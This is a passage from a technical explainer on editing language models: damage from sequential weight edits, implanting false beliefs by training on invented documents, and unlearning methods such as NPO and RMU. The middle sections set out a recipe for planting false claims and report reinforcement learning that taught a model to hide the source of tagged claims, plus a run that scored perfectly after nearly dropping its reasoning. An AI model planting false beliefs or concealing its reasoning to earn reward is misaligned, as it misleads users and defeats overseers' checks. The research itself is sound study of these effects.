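Every change lowered the scores, and the last lowered them most. The standard test cuts off the model's output once it is as long as the correct answer. When allowed to continue, an edited model often gave the right answer and then added more text. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 1st, but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd".

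How much this matters depends on the use. A person could still pick Röntgen's name out of the repetitions, but software that copies the output into a form couldn't, and an answer with two dates is wrong in either case. Some of the extra text may not be caused by the edit, since models without chat training often keep generating text after an answer. But ROME's score still fell by 37 points on Llama 2 7B Chat, which has had that training.

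The usual benchmarks also contain few long answers. Park and Jo found that the new answer is a single token for Llama 3 8B in 98% of CounterFact's edits. Those edits can't show whether a model would get a later token wrong in a longer answer, such as a supplier's full address.

Even the realistic scores come from models edited only once. When the researchers made 1,000 edits in a row, the success rate of most methods fell close to zero.

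## How damage builds up over many edits

One edit to a model's weights usually does little harm beyond its own subject, but many edits to the same model can ruin it. A company that corrected ten facts every working day would reach 1,000 edits in about five months. After 1,000 edits, most of the methods tested in *The Mirage of Model Editing* had almost stopped working.

Sequential editing means applying edits one after another to the same model. In batch editing, the editor collects the edits and computes one change for all of them. Batch editing works far better for large numbers of edits, but new facts keep arriving, so an editor can't collect them all first. Each sequential edit leaves small errors in the weight matrix, and the next edit starts from a matrix that already contains them.

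### How fast the weights drift

When adding a new edit, an editor can treat the earlier ones in different ways:

- Ignore them, and compute each change as if it were the only one. ROME and the basic form of MEMIT do this.
- Protect them, by adding their keys to the keys that the new change should leave alone. AlphaEdit does this.
- Reproduce the joint solution, so that after every edit the weights are exactly what one batch computation over all the edits so far would have given.

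In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues prove upper limits on how far the weights can move after t edits. The limit grows in proportion to t if the editor ignores earlier edits, and to 1 + log t if the editor protects them. It is constant if every step reproduces the joint solution.

They also give an example, small enough to work by hand, in which the weights grow this way. The matrix is a single number, every key and K₀K₀ᵀ equal 1, and every edit has the same error to correct, which we can set to 1. The table shows the total change to the weight.

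| Number of edits | Earlier edits ignored | Earlier edits protected | Joint solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.02 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.20 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.79 | 1.00 |

An editor who ignores earlier edits adds another half each time, even long after the output has passed its target. Protecting earlier edits shrinks the steps to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but their sum still grows without limit. The joint solution accounts for how much of the correction earlier edits have already made, so the total settles at 1.

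This is a worst case, because every edit pushes in the same direction. The proofs also assume that keys and errors stay below a fixed size, which stops being true as a model breaks down. When Liu and colleagues ran MEMIT with protection for earlier edits, the weights grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits, and the model's accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative fell sharply at the same time.

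### Reaching the joint solution one edit at a time

Reproducing the joint solution might seem to require storing every edit and starting again each time. Liu and colleagues avoid this by keeping one matrix in storage:

A_j = λ1 (k₁k₁ᵀ + … + k_jk_jᵀ) + λ2 K₀K₀ᵀ

It combines the keys of all j edits so far with those of the knowledge to preserve. A new edit with key k only adds λ1 kkᵀ to it. If Δ_j is the total change so far and r is the new edit's error, measured on the original weights, the new total is

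Δ_{j+1} = Δ_j + λ1 (r − Δ_j k) kᵀ A_{j+1}⁻¹

The term Δ_j k is what earlier edits have added to the output for this key. Subtracting it prevents the overshoot in the table. The stored matrix takes about 0.8 GB per edited layer for Llama 3 8B, whether the editor has made ten edits or 10,000.

Liu and colleagues tested this on CounterFact with 10,000 edits, made one at a time. With either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the chat version of Llama 3 8B failed after about 2,000 edits, losing the edited facts and its general language ability together. With the joint-solution version of AlphaEdit, the model still gave the new answer 92.5% of the time after all 10,000 edits, and 71.4% when the prompt was paraphrased.

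With the joint-solution version of MEMIT on Qwen3 8B, the edit success rate fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000. Over the same edits, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. At every stage, only about half of the paraphrased prompts produced the new answer, so the method limits deterioration but doesn't make individual edits carry over better to new wordings.

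Rounding errors can undo some of the benefit. The fastest version of the method finished 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in about nine hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT, but it builds each step on the previous step's results, so it carries small errors forward. On Qwen3 8B, its success rate ended at 81.2%. A slower version keeps a second running sum, of each error times its key, and recomputes the weights from the original weights every time. It matched batch editing exactly, at 91.3%. In principle, an editor could also use these two sums to remove a single edit by subtracting its terms.

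The mathematical guarantee holds for one layer, or for several layers with independent targets. In MEMIT's usual procedure, changing an early layer alters the keys in later ones, so the stored sums become outdated. The method still achieved 93.8% success after 10,000 edits with this procedure, compared with 92.1% for batch editing, provided the editor computed each new target on the current model.

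Matching the results of a single batch edit helps only if the batch edit works. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit's success rate dropped significantly when it made 10,000 edits to the small model Phi-2 in one batch. This is probably because AlphaEdit can change the model only in certain directions, which don't have enough room for 10,000 new facts.

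### Why larger weights do harm

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) explains how growth in one matrix can damage unrelated abilities. A layer with larger weights adds more to the vectors passing through the model, so it can outweigh the other layers. This helps the model produce the new fact, but other tasks may depend on what the other layers contribute.

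Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The norm of the edited matrices, a measure of their overall size, grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit. The edited models were also overconfident in the new facts, giving them an average probability of 75% after AlphaEdit and 99% after a batch version of ROME. The unedited model gave facts it knew an average of 49%. Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits without losing performance on six standard language tasks by stopping the search for each new value once the new answer was the most likely one, and by penalising growth of the matrix.

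Another remedy keeps the norm exactly constant. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) multiply the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding a correction to it. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. In their tests, the edited models kept about 96% of their general ability.

A model can still deteriorate when the norm of its weights stays constant, so something other than their size must also matter. In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B long passages to learn, one at a time, whereas most studies use short facts. With Xu and colleagues' method, the model's scores on three language tasks had dropped substantially after 200 edits and were close to zero after 500.

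### The directions that general ability depends on

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, argue that it matters which directions in the matrix the edits disturb. They use the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along direction v, multiplies this by the strength σ, and outputs the result along direction u. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest.

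Zhang and colleagues first rebuilt the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 8B using only their strongest components, which made up 5% of the total strength. The model kept about 63% of its performance on four language tasks, but most of these tasks offer only two answers, so a model can get many right by guessing.

The next experiment, which added random noise of the same overall size to different groups of directions, is more convincing. Noise in the strongest directions sharply reduced performance, while noise in the weakest had little or no effect.

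They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. The model seemed fine for about ten rounds. After that, both the edits and its general ability deteriorated quickly, and by round 20 the strongest directions were almost perpendicular to the original ones. This may also explain why a constant norm didn't protect the models in the *ManiEdit* experiments, because multiplying by an orthogonal matrix leaves every singular value unchanged but can turn the output directions.

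Zhang and colleagues' remedy, REVIVE, filters each change before applying it. It expresses the change in terms of the original matrix's directions and removes every part that reads from or writes to a protected direction. The filter works with any method that adds a correction to the weights.

Without the filter, Llama 3 8B scored close to zero on general language tasks after 3,000 MEMIT edits, and it had collapsed after 8,000 AlphaEdit edits. With the filter, the edited models kept an average of 86% of their original performance after 10,000 edits. On GPT-J, one measure of a matrix's size rose from 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 MEMIT edits, but only to 163 with the filter. Zhang and colleagues also tested 20,000 edits on CounterFact, and the filtered versions of the methods still did much better than the unfiltered ones.

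These results are good evidence that disturbing the dominant directions causes much of the damage. They don't show that protecting those directions preserves everything a user cares about, because the tests were mostly short classification tasks, which don't require a model to weigh one source of information against another.

### Judging between conflicting documents

An agent often has to choose between what its model learned in training and information from a document in its context window. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested whether editing some facts affects this choice for unedited facts.

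Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5 7B with several methods, including a cautiously tuned LoRA. The test used 174 other facts that the original model knew well. For each one, Anand showed the model a passage that agreed with its answer, reported a genuine update, made a false claim, or made a false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. The score was

M = log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer)

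A value far from zero means the model strongly prefers one answer. If its judgement is good, its strong preferences will usually be right, so a business could act on those answers and have a person check the rest. Anand ranked the answers by strength of preference and measured the error rate while accepting more of them. The area under the resulting curve summarises the errors, and a larger area is worse.

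| After 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of M on false claims, relative to the original | Increase in judgement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits (control) | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise of matching size (control) | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Cautious LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

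The cautious LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged, but the model became much worse at judging evidence. Among the quarter of answers with the strongest preferences, its error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. The LoRA model relied more on its remembered answers and the MEMIT model relied more on passages, but neither varied this reliance enough from case to case, and the harm to their judgement was about the same.

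Anand then had the models answer questions using a search system. Each question had a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, mixed in with 600 irrelevant documents. Anand ran the search once and gave every model the same results, so differences in retrieval couldn't affect the comparison. Accuracy fell from 0.592 for the original model to 0.471 for the LoRA model and 0.454 for the MEMIT model. The test was harsher than normal use because every question came with all three competing documents.

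### What the controls rule out

The run with no edits reproduced the original results exactly, so the testing procedure didn't cause the change. In another control, Anand added random noise to the same layers, equal in size to the LoRA's changes. This did almost no harm, so the size of the LoRA's changes can't explain the result.

Anand also added noise at five strengths to test how general damage affects judgement. Even noise that cut the MMLU score to 0.3725 raised the error measure by only 0.088, while MEMIT raised it by more with an MMLU score of 0.6050. A uniform drop in confidence can't be the cause either, because the measure depends only on how the answers rank.

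The last control paired each edit with the target from a different fact. With an aggressively tuned LoRA and 100 edits, these scrambled edits narrowed the spread of M as much as the real ones, so Anand treats that model's result as a side effect of finetuning in general. At 1,000 edits, the scrambled edits damaged the models too badly for a useful comparison, so it is unclear how much of the cautious LoRA's effect comes from the facts it learned and how much from 1,000 rounds of finetuning.

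The LoRA model was also damaged. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, roughly tripled from 9.80 to 28.96. The strongest noise produced a similar perplexity, 25.97, and about four fifths as much harm to judgement, though it also wrecked the MMLU score. An unchanged MMLU score is also weaker evidence than its four decimal places suggest. All of Anand's scores are multiples of 0.0025, which points to a test of 400 questions, and chance alone could easily move a score on such a test by two percentage points.

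MEMIT is arguably the better evidence that editing can damage a model's judgement separately from its general ability. It raised perplexity only to 11.49 and lowered the MMLU score by about two points, but it harmed judgement nearly as much as the LoRA did.

MEMIT also shows how changes that are harmless alone can combine. It alters five layers, and Anand applied each layer's change to the original model separately. Separately, the changes narrowed the spread of M by a total of about 3%, but together they narrowed it by 38%.

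On a second model, Mistral 7B, the cautious LoRA again harmed judgement far more than noise did. The increase in error ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending on the order of the same 1,000 edits, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

### Perfect edit scores on a broken model

Three of the five model-method combinations Anand tested fell to about 0.25 on MMLU after 1,000 edits, the score expected from random guessing. They were AlphaEdit on Qwen, MEMIT on Mistral and the aggressive LoRA on Mistral. Throughout these runs, edit success stayed at 1.00 and the test of neighbouring facts looked normal.

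A broken model can get a perfect score because the usual test compares only the probabilities of the new and old answers. Anyone who looked only at the editing scores would have concluded that all 1,000 edits worked.

### When does AlphaEdit break down?

Published results for AlphaEdit seem to conflict. *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that models' general abilities stayed largely intact after 100 sequential edits to medical facts. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the score on school mathematics problems fell only from 77.9% to 76.5%, whereas with MEMIT it fell to zero within 50 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the method's original results and found it stable up to 3,000 edits, but not after about 5,000.

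| Study | Model | Edits per weight change | AlphaEdit's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand | Qwen2.5 7B | 50 to 200 | Intact after 100 edits; MMLU between 0.23 and 0.58 after 1,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, chat version | 1 | Failing after about 2,000 |
| Suresh and Hariharan | Models from the original AlphaEdit tests | 100 | Stable to 3,000, worse after about 5,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 100 | Collapsed after 8,000 |

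The studies mostly agree once you account for the number of edits. A test that stops at 100 edits can't detect damage that appears at 1,000, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, MEMIT also caused no apparent damage in the first half of the run.

The set-up explains some of the remaining differences. Making edits in larger batches seems to help. After 1,000 edits in Anand's study, AlphaEdit scored 0.575 on MMLU with batches of 200 and 0.2275 with batches of 50. But each of these scores came from a single run. In the main set-up, changing only the order of the edits gave scores of 0.275, 0.245 and 0.5175, so one run is not enough to establish where a method breaks down.

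Anand's version of AlphaEdit may also have protected existing knowledge less well than usual. To save time, Anand estimated the safe directions from a sample of 20,000 instead of the usual 100,000. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that any such estimate is imperfect, so each edit slightly alters knowledge it should preserve, and these changes accumulate.

Whether an edited model looks stable depends on the test. Chen and colleagues' 100 medical edits slightly raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on mathematics, from 81.9% to 83.6%. But its accuracy on the medical questions in MMLU fell by 28.3%, even though nobody had edited those facts. Someone who tested only mathematics would have missed the damage to medical knowledge, which the edits were meant to improve.

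### Testing a model between edits

An editor therefore needs to test the model's abilities and judgement as well as the edited facts. These tests should run after every batch, because a model can seem to work well for 1,000 edits and fail over the next 1,000. If the editor saves a copy of the weights each time, a bad result loses only one batch of edits instead of the whole series.

The ability tests should cover subjects both close to the edits and far from them. They should also have the model write full answers, since a multiple-choice score can stay the same while the model's general language ability gets worse. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text as well takes little compute and would have caught the damage to Anand's LoRA model.

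The editor can test the model's judgement by giving it documents that disagree about unedited facts and checking which ones its answers follow. Refusals also need testing, because Suresh and Hariharan found that large numbers of AlphaEdit edits made models worse at deciding which requests to refuse, even though the edits only concerned facts.

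## Implanting a belief by training on invented documents

Locate-then-edit methods change one association at a time, so they work best for a claim that fits in a short sentence. Synthetic document finetuning can implant a claim with many parts and consequences by training a model on thousands of invented documents, all written as if the claim were true.

Safety researchers mainly use this method for experiments. For instance, they may want to see how a model acts when it believes a test is real use, but saying so in the prompt may not convince it.

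### From one claim to 40,000 documents

One claim that Slocum and colleagues implanted is that cakes should bake at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C). Their procedure has four steps:

1. Describe a world. The editor writes several paragraphs about a world where 450°F is the standard, including the reasons for it and its effects. This settles some of the questions that a bare edit leaves open about connected beliefs.
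2. Generate documents. A language model lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and comes up with specific ideas for each type. It then writes the documents and revises them.
3. Add ordinary text. The editor puts a short tag at the start of each invented document and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Finetune. The editor trains a LoRA adapter on the mixture, using the pretraining objective.

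The error score for an invented document counts only the document's own tokens, not the tag. The model therefore learns to predict the document when the tag comes first, but doesn't learn to write the tag. Without the tag and the web pages, models tended to bring up the implanted claim where it didn't belong. One model, trained on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval, mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy.

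For each claim, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents and 40,000 web pages. The invented documents averaged about 500 tokens each, for a total of 20 million, and cost about $80 per claim to generate. Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were usually enough for a model to start giving the false answer.

Documents implanted a belief better when they stated the claim directly and agreed with the world description. Their realism and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them mattered much less. Varying the documents had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers about the claim's distant consequences. Paraphrases of the world description could teach a model to repeat 450°F, but varied documents were much better at getting it to use that temperature elsewhere.

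### Three parts of belief depth

Belief depth is how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. Slocum and colleagues measured it by testing whether the model uses the claim when reasoning about distantly related questions, whether it sticks to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal vectors represent the claim the way they represent true statements. They tested 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility.

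| Grade | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
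| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

They compared document training with prompting and with AlphaEdit, which limits changes to directions that have little effect on preserved facts. For prompting, a Claude model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and they used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split each world description into single-sentence edits.

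The tests of distant reasoning never mentioned the claim. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version, and the researchers dropped unclear answers. Prompting and document training both did well except on some egregious claims, while AlphaEdit mostly failed.

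AlphaEdit failed partly because of the format of its edits. An edit such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is too short to identify the amendment, but adding the missing context makes the vector that the method uses as a key less distinct. Making more edits per claim didn't consistently help.

Slocum and colleagues warned models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the false claim for four turns. Models given the claim in a prompt often abandoned it, but models trained on the invented documents mostly kept to it and sometimes defended it with details from the invented world.

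Longer reasoning made little difference either. Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason before answering, changed its position in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. One trace included the common advice of 350°F but still ended with 450°F. The researchers suspect that training had given models little reason to question their existing beliefs, so later models may behave differently.

The third part requires a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vector for a statement and labels it true or false. Slocum and colleagues trained one on general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. Whether a claim had been implanted by prompting or by document training, the probe usually labelled the implanted version true and the original version false.

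In a harder follow-up test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 topics they had left alone, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics to classify the remaining one. The probes could use any consistent difference between true and false statements, including implanted ones. They detected most of the implanted falsehoods. Of those implanted by training on documents, however, they missed every claim about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events.

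| Method | Distant reasoning | Under challenge | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Good | Often gives way | Passes the ordinary probe, fails the harder one |
| AlphaEdit | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Document training | Good, weaker for egregious claims | Holds for most claims | Passes the ordinary probe; only the most plausible claims pass the harder one |

The results for the most plausible grade of claims are inflated because the unedited model already favoured many of them. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false version, in which nothing happened, seemed more likely to the model. A probe's success also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the implanted claims, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected that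 difference.

### Why some claims stay brittle

The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Training had evidently added a new answer without removing the old one, and the form of the question affected which one the model gave.

This is probably because so much of the model's other knowledge still fits the real law. Vast numbers of pretraining documents cover orbits, tides and satellites, and training on 40,000 new ones can't overwrite everything the model learned from them. When asked to look for errors, the model may draw on this older material. Much less text conflicts with an invented decision by a golfer.

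Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which claims a model would adopt from the probability that the unedited model gave to the false answer. That probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in most of their measures. Egregious claims also needed more varied training data. For one such claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%.

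These results fit Quine's view that central statements are harder to revise because many others depend on them. But they don't show that centrality is the cause, since a claim like the inverse cube law is both very implausible and connected to many other claims. A better test would use absurd claims with few consequences.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, implanted several claims of roughly this kind in Qwen3 14B, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a programming textbook. Across five claims, the models gave the false version 93% of the time, in tests that included pressure over several turns. This suggests that a claim's connections matter more than its absurdity, though the training recipe and tests differed from those of Slocum and colleagues.

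### A model that accepts whatever a tag states

Document training normally needs a new run for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model, Qwen3 8B, to accept any claim placed inside a special tag in its system prompt.

Each training example has a claim in the tag, followed by a document written as if that claim were true. Over thousands of claims, the model can learn both the individual claims and a general rule for using the tag. Sutradhar and Roger included some true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to treat tagged claims as false. They also added ordinary questions with no tag or an irrelevant one, to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

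The belief rate counts an answer only if the model acts on the claim without mentioning the tag or prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. It was measured with simple questions about claims that were not in the training data.

| Claims used in training | Belief rate on unseen claims |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

Between 100 and 10,000 training claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 to the rate on unseen claims, but those came from the same generator as the training claims. On claims from two public datasets, the rate was only about 0.16 after training on 100 claims and 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, acted on about 90% of the tagged claims, but it did so without citing its source at most 20% of the time. It seems to have treated most of them as instructions.

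The effect was also weaker when users challenged the model. After a user told it twice that it was wrong, the model still held to the claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on documents about a single claim held to it more often than either.

### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the tag. The reward was 1 for an answer that followed the claim without naming the source, and 0 otherwise. With this training, the model held to its claim in 55% of conversations, up from 47%.

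This training also made the belief rate less trustworthy. Before it, a mention of the tag was a useful sign that the model was following the prompt instead of drawing on knowledge. Afterwards, the lack of a mention was much weaker evidence of belief, because a model that had only learned to hide its source would earn the same reward as one that treated the claim as known.

One abandoned run had a belief rate of 1.0, the highest possible, but the model had almost stopped writing out its reasoning. Someone who saw only the score would have picked it as the best model.

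The researchers therefore also used a measure that wasn't part of the reward. It used the Jacobian lens, which converts a model's internal vectors into the words they would make likely. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the lens's top ten words expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken", just after the model had read the tag. In the original model, the average count was 0.534 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. After document training, before any reinforcement learning, it was 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones.

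After training, the model showed almost no internal sign of treating a tagged falsehood as false. But training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag in the system prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3. Training may have made the model less likely to flag falsehoods anywhere in the system prompt, which would be a side effect rather than a sign of deeper belief.

### Telling real things from invented ones

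Invented documents often describe people, companies and products that don't exist, in the same confident tone as real documents. Nutter and colleagues found that training a model on such documents can make it more willing to accept other invented things, an effect they call reality drift.

To measure it, they gave models text such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Tavoxidine is a made-up name that the training documents never mention. If b is the share of this probability that goes to "real", then

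separation = average b for real things − average b for made-up things

A model that tells them apart perfectly scores 100%. Sutradhar and Roger ran a similar test on 25 models, each trained on documents about one false claim.

| | Nutter and colleagues | Sutradhar and Roger |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 8B |
| Separation before training | 87.3% | 93.8% |
| Separation after training | 67.4% | 62.0% |
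| Real things | Seemed less real | Hardly changed |
| Made-up things | Seemed more real | b rose from 0.8% to 34.3% |
| General ability | Fell from 78.9% to 63.6% | No clear change |

In both studies, implanting a single claim caused a large loss of separation. Their results conflict on whether real things lose credibility and whether general ability suffers, perhaps because they used different training recipes and ability tests. Nutter and colleagues also found that the models' preferences between pairs of options became much less decisive.

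The damage was greater in models trained to have a behavioural habit, such as promoting themselves. In Qwen3 14B, separation fell from 87.4% to 31.4%, and the average probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%. A bakery agent with this damage might be quicker to accept an invented supplier as a real company, though neither study tested such decisions.

Unrelated factual knowledge may be less affected. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* used probes on Llama 3 8B and found that unrelated control beliefs stayed largely stable after training on the documents.

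Nutter and colleagues suspect that the drift arises because the new training interferes with post-training. Their remedy, grafting, trains the adapter on the pretrained model and then adds it to the finished assistant:

θ_grafted = θ_assistant + Δ_pretrained

The grafted models kept a separation of 80.5% and nearly all their general ability. The implanted claims were somewhat weaker, at 82% compared with 93%, but this doesn't explain the higher separation. When the researchers stopped ordinary document training early, with the claims at 84%, separation was only 60.3%. Grafting requires access to the pretrained weights, which not every developer releases.

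A simpler remedy is the tag that Slocum and colleagues put before each document. In the models with behavioural habits, the tag lowered the average b for made-up things from 58.8% to 27.7%, but it also weakened the habits. Some drift remained, because the unedited model's b was at most 12.6%, given its separation of 87.4%.

Training on a narrow subject also leaves traces in a model's internal vectors. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared these vectors before and after such training, and could identify the subject from the differences on the first few tokens of random text. Slocum and colleagues found that models often named the implanted claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs.

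### Is "belief" the right word?

Sutradhar and Roger use "belief" in a limited sense, to mean that a model behaves as if a claim were true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar view of belief in general, that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it is a good way to predict what it will do. If a model uses 450°F in oven code and budget estimates, and defends that temperature in an argument, then saying it believes cakes bake at 450°F is a concise way to predict much of its behavior.

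There is also evidence that document-trained models aren't just pretending. Slocum and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It gave the false answer to direct questions, but did poorly when they also told it to examine its reasoning. They also trained a model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend, and it stopped giving the false answers once they removed the instructions. Pretending therefore has different effects from accepting a claim, and document training produces something closer to acceptance.

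The main argument against calling the result a "belief" is that beliefs normally respond to evidence. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, the models could recognise from this notice that the documents were false. A person who understood such a notice would have good reason not to believe what followed, but training on the documents still implanted the more plausible claims about as well as it did without the notice. The notice made training less effective only for egregious claims.

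A defender of the word "belief" could reply that this concerns how the model acquired the claim, not how the model uses it afterwards. People also pick up beliefs from repetition, and sometimes remember a rumour but forget that someone disproved it.

That reply works for the cake claim but not for the inverse cube law, which the model applied when answering physics questions but rejected when asked to find errors. Neither "belief" nor "disbelief" predicts both results, so in such cases it is more accurate to report them separately. Which result matters depends on the use. A recipe assistant mainly needs to give consistent answers, but a safety experiment can fail if the model shows any sign of treating the claim as false.

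## Removing knowledge from a model and from the agent around it

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Developers want to remove private data, copyrighted text, and knowledge that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. If the model is part of an agent, the same knowledge may be in the agent's notes or in documents its tools can reach, so changing the model's weights may not be enough.

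### The ideal result

A developer starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model then behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining it that way would work, but the developer would have to pay for pretraining again.

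A model retrained without the forget set can still answer some of the questions in it correctly. Suppose the set contains an exam question about which vitamin prevents scurvy. The retrained model would still answer "vitamin C", because many other texts contain the fact. A score of 0% on such a forget set would suggest that something had gone wrong. But if the forget set contains a customer's date of birth, which appears nowhere else, the retrained model should do no better than chance.

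Safety researchers usually want to remove a whole capability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compares an unlearned model with an "oracle", a model trained on the same data minus everything directly related to that capability. In this case the forget set is only a sample of texts on the subject, and those texts needn't have been in the training data.

### Three methods and how they protect the retain set

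Gradient difference is ordinary training with one sign reversed:

L = −L_forget + α L_retain

Both terms on the right are the usual prediction error, one on the forget set and one on the retain set. Lowering L raises the error on the forget set and reduces it on the retain set, and α sets how much the retain set counts. With α = 0 the method becomes gradient ascent, which doesn't protect the retain set.

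The error has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering L even after an answer is forgotten, for example by reducing its probability from one in a million to one in a billion. These further changes can severely damage the model's other abilities. A related method, KL minimisation, replaces L_retain with a penalty for any change in the model's next-token probabilities on retain text. It therefore preserves the original model's behaviour on that text, including its mistakes.

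Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes the push against an answer fade as the answer becomes less likely. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) adapted it from a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, keeping only the rejected ones. Let r be the probability of a forget-set answer under the current model, divided by its probability under the original model. Then

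L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

This loss can't fall below zero, which makes training more stable, as *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) explains. Its gradient weights each answer by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), while gradient ascent gives every answer a weight of 1.

| How likely the answer still is, compared with the start | Push with β = 0.1 | Push with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1 | 1 |
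| One hundredth | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| One millionth | 0.40 | Almost 0 |

In this form, NPO has no retain term, so it protects other knowledge only by making smaller updates as the model forgets the target data. Developers often add a retain loss or a KL penalty.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, targets the vectors inside the model instead of its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it along with a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The loss is

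L_RMU = average over forget text of ‖h − c·u‖² + α · average over retain text of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the model's vector for a token at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's vector there, u is a random direction and c sets the length of the target vector. The first term pulls all the vectors for forget text towards one meaningless point, which leaves later layers little useful information. The second term keeps the vectors for retain text close to their original values.

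These protections are incomplete. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used RMU to lower Llama 3.1 8B's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a general exam, also fell, from 65.1% to 52.8%. A damaged model scores low on everything, so *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) warns against treating low WMDP accuracy alone as evidence of selective forgetting.

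### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

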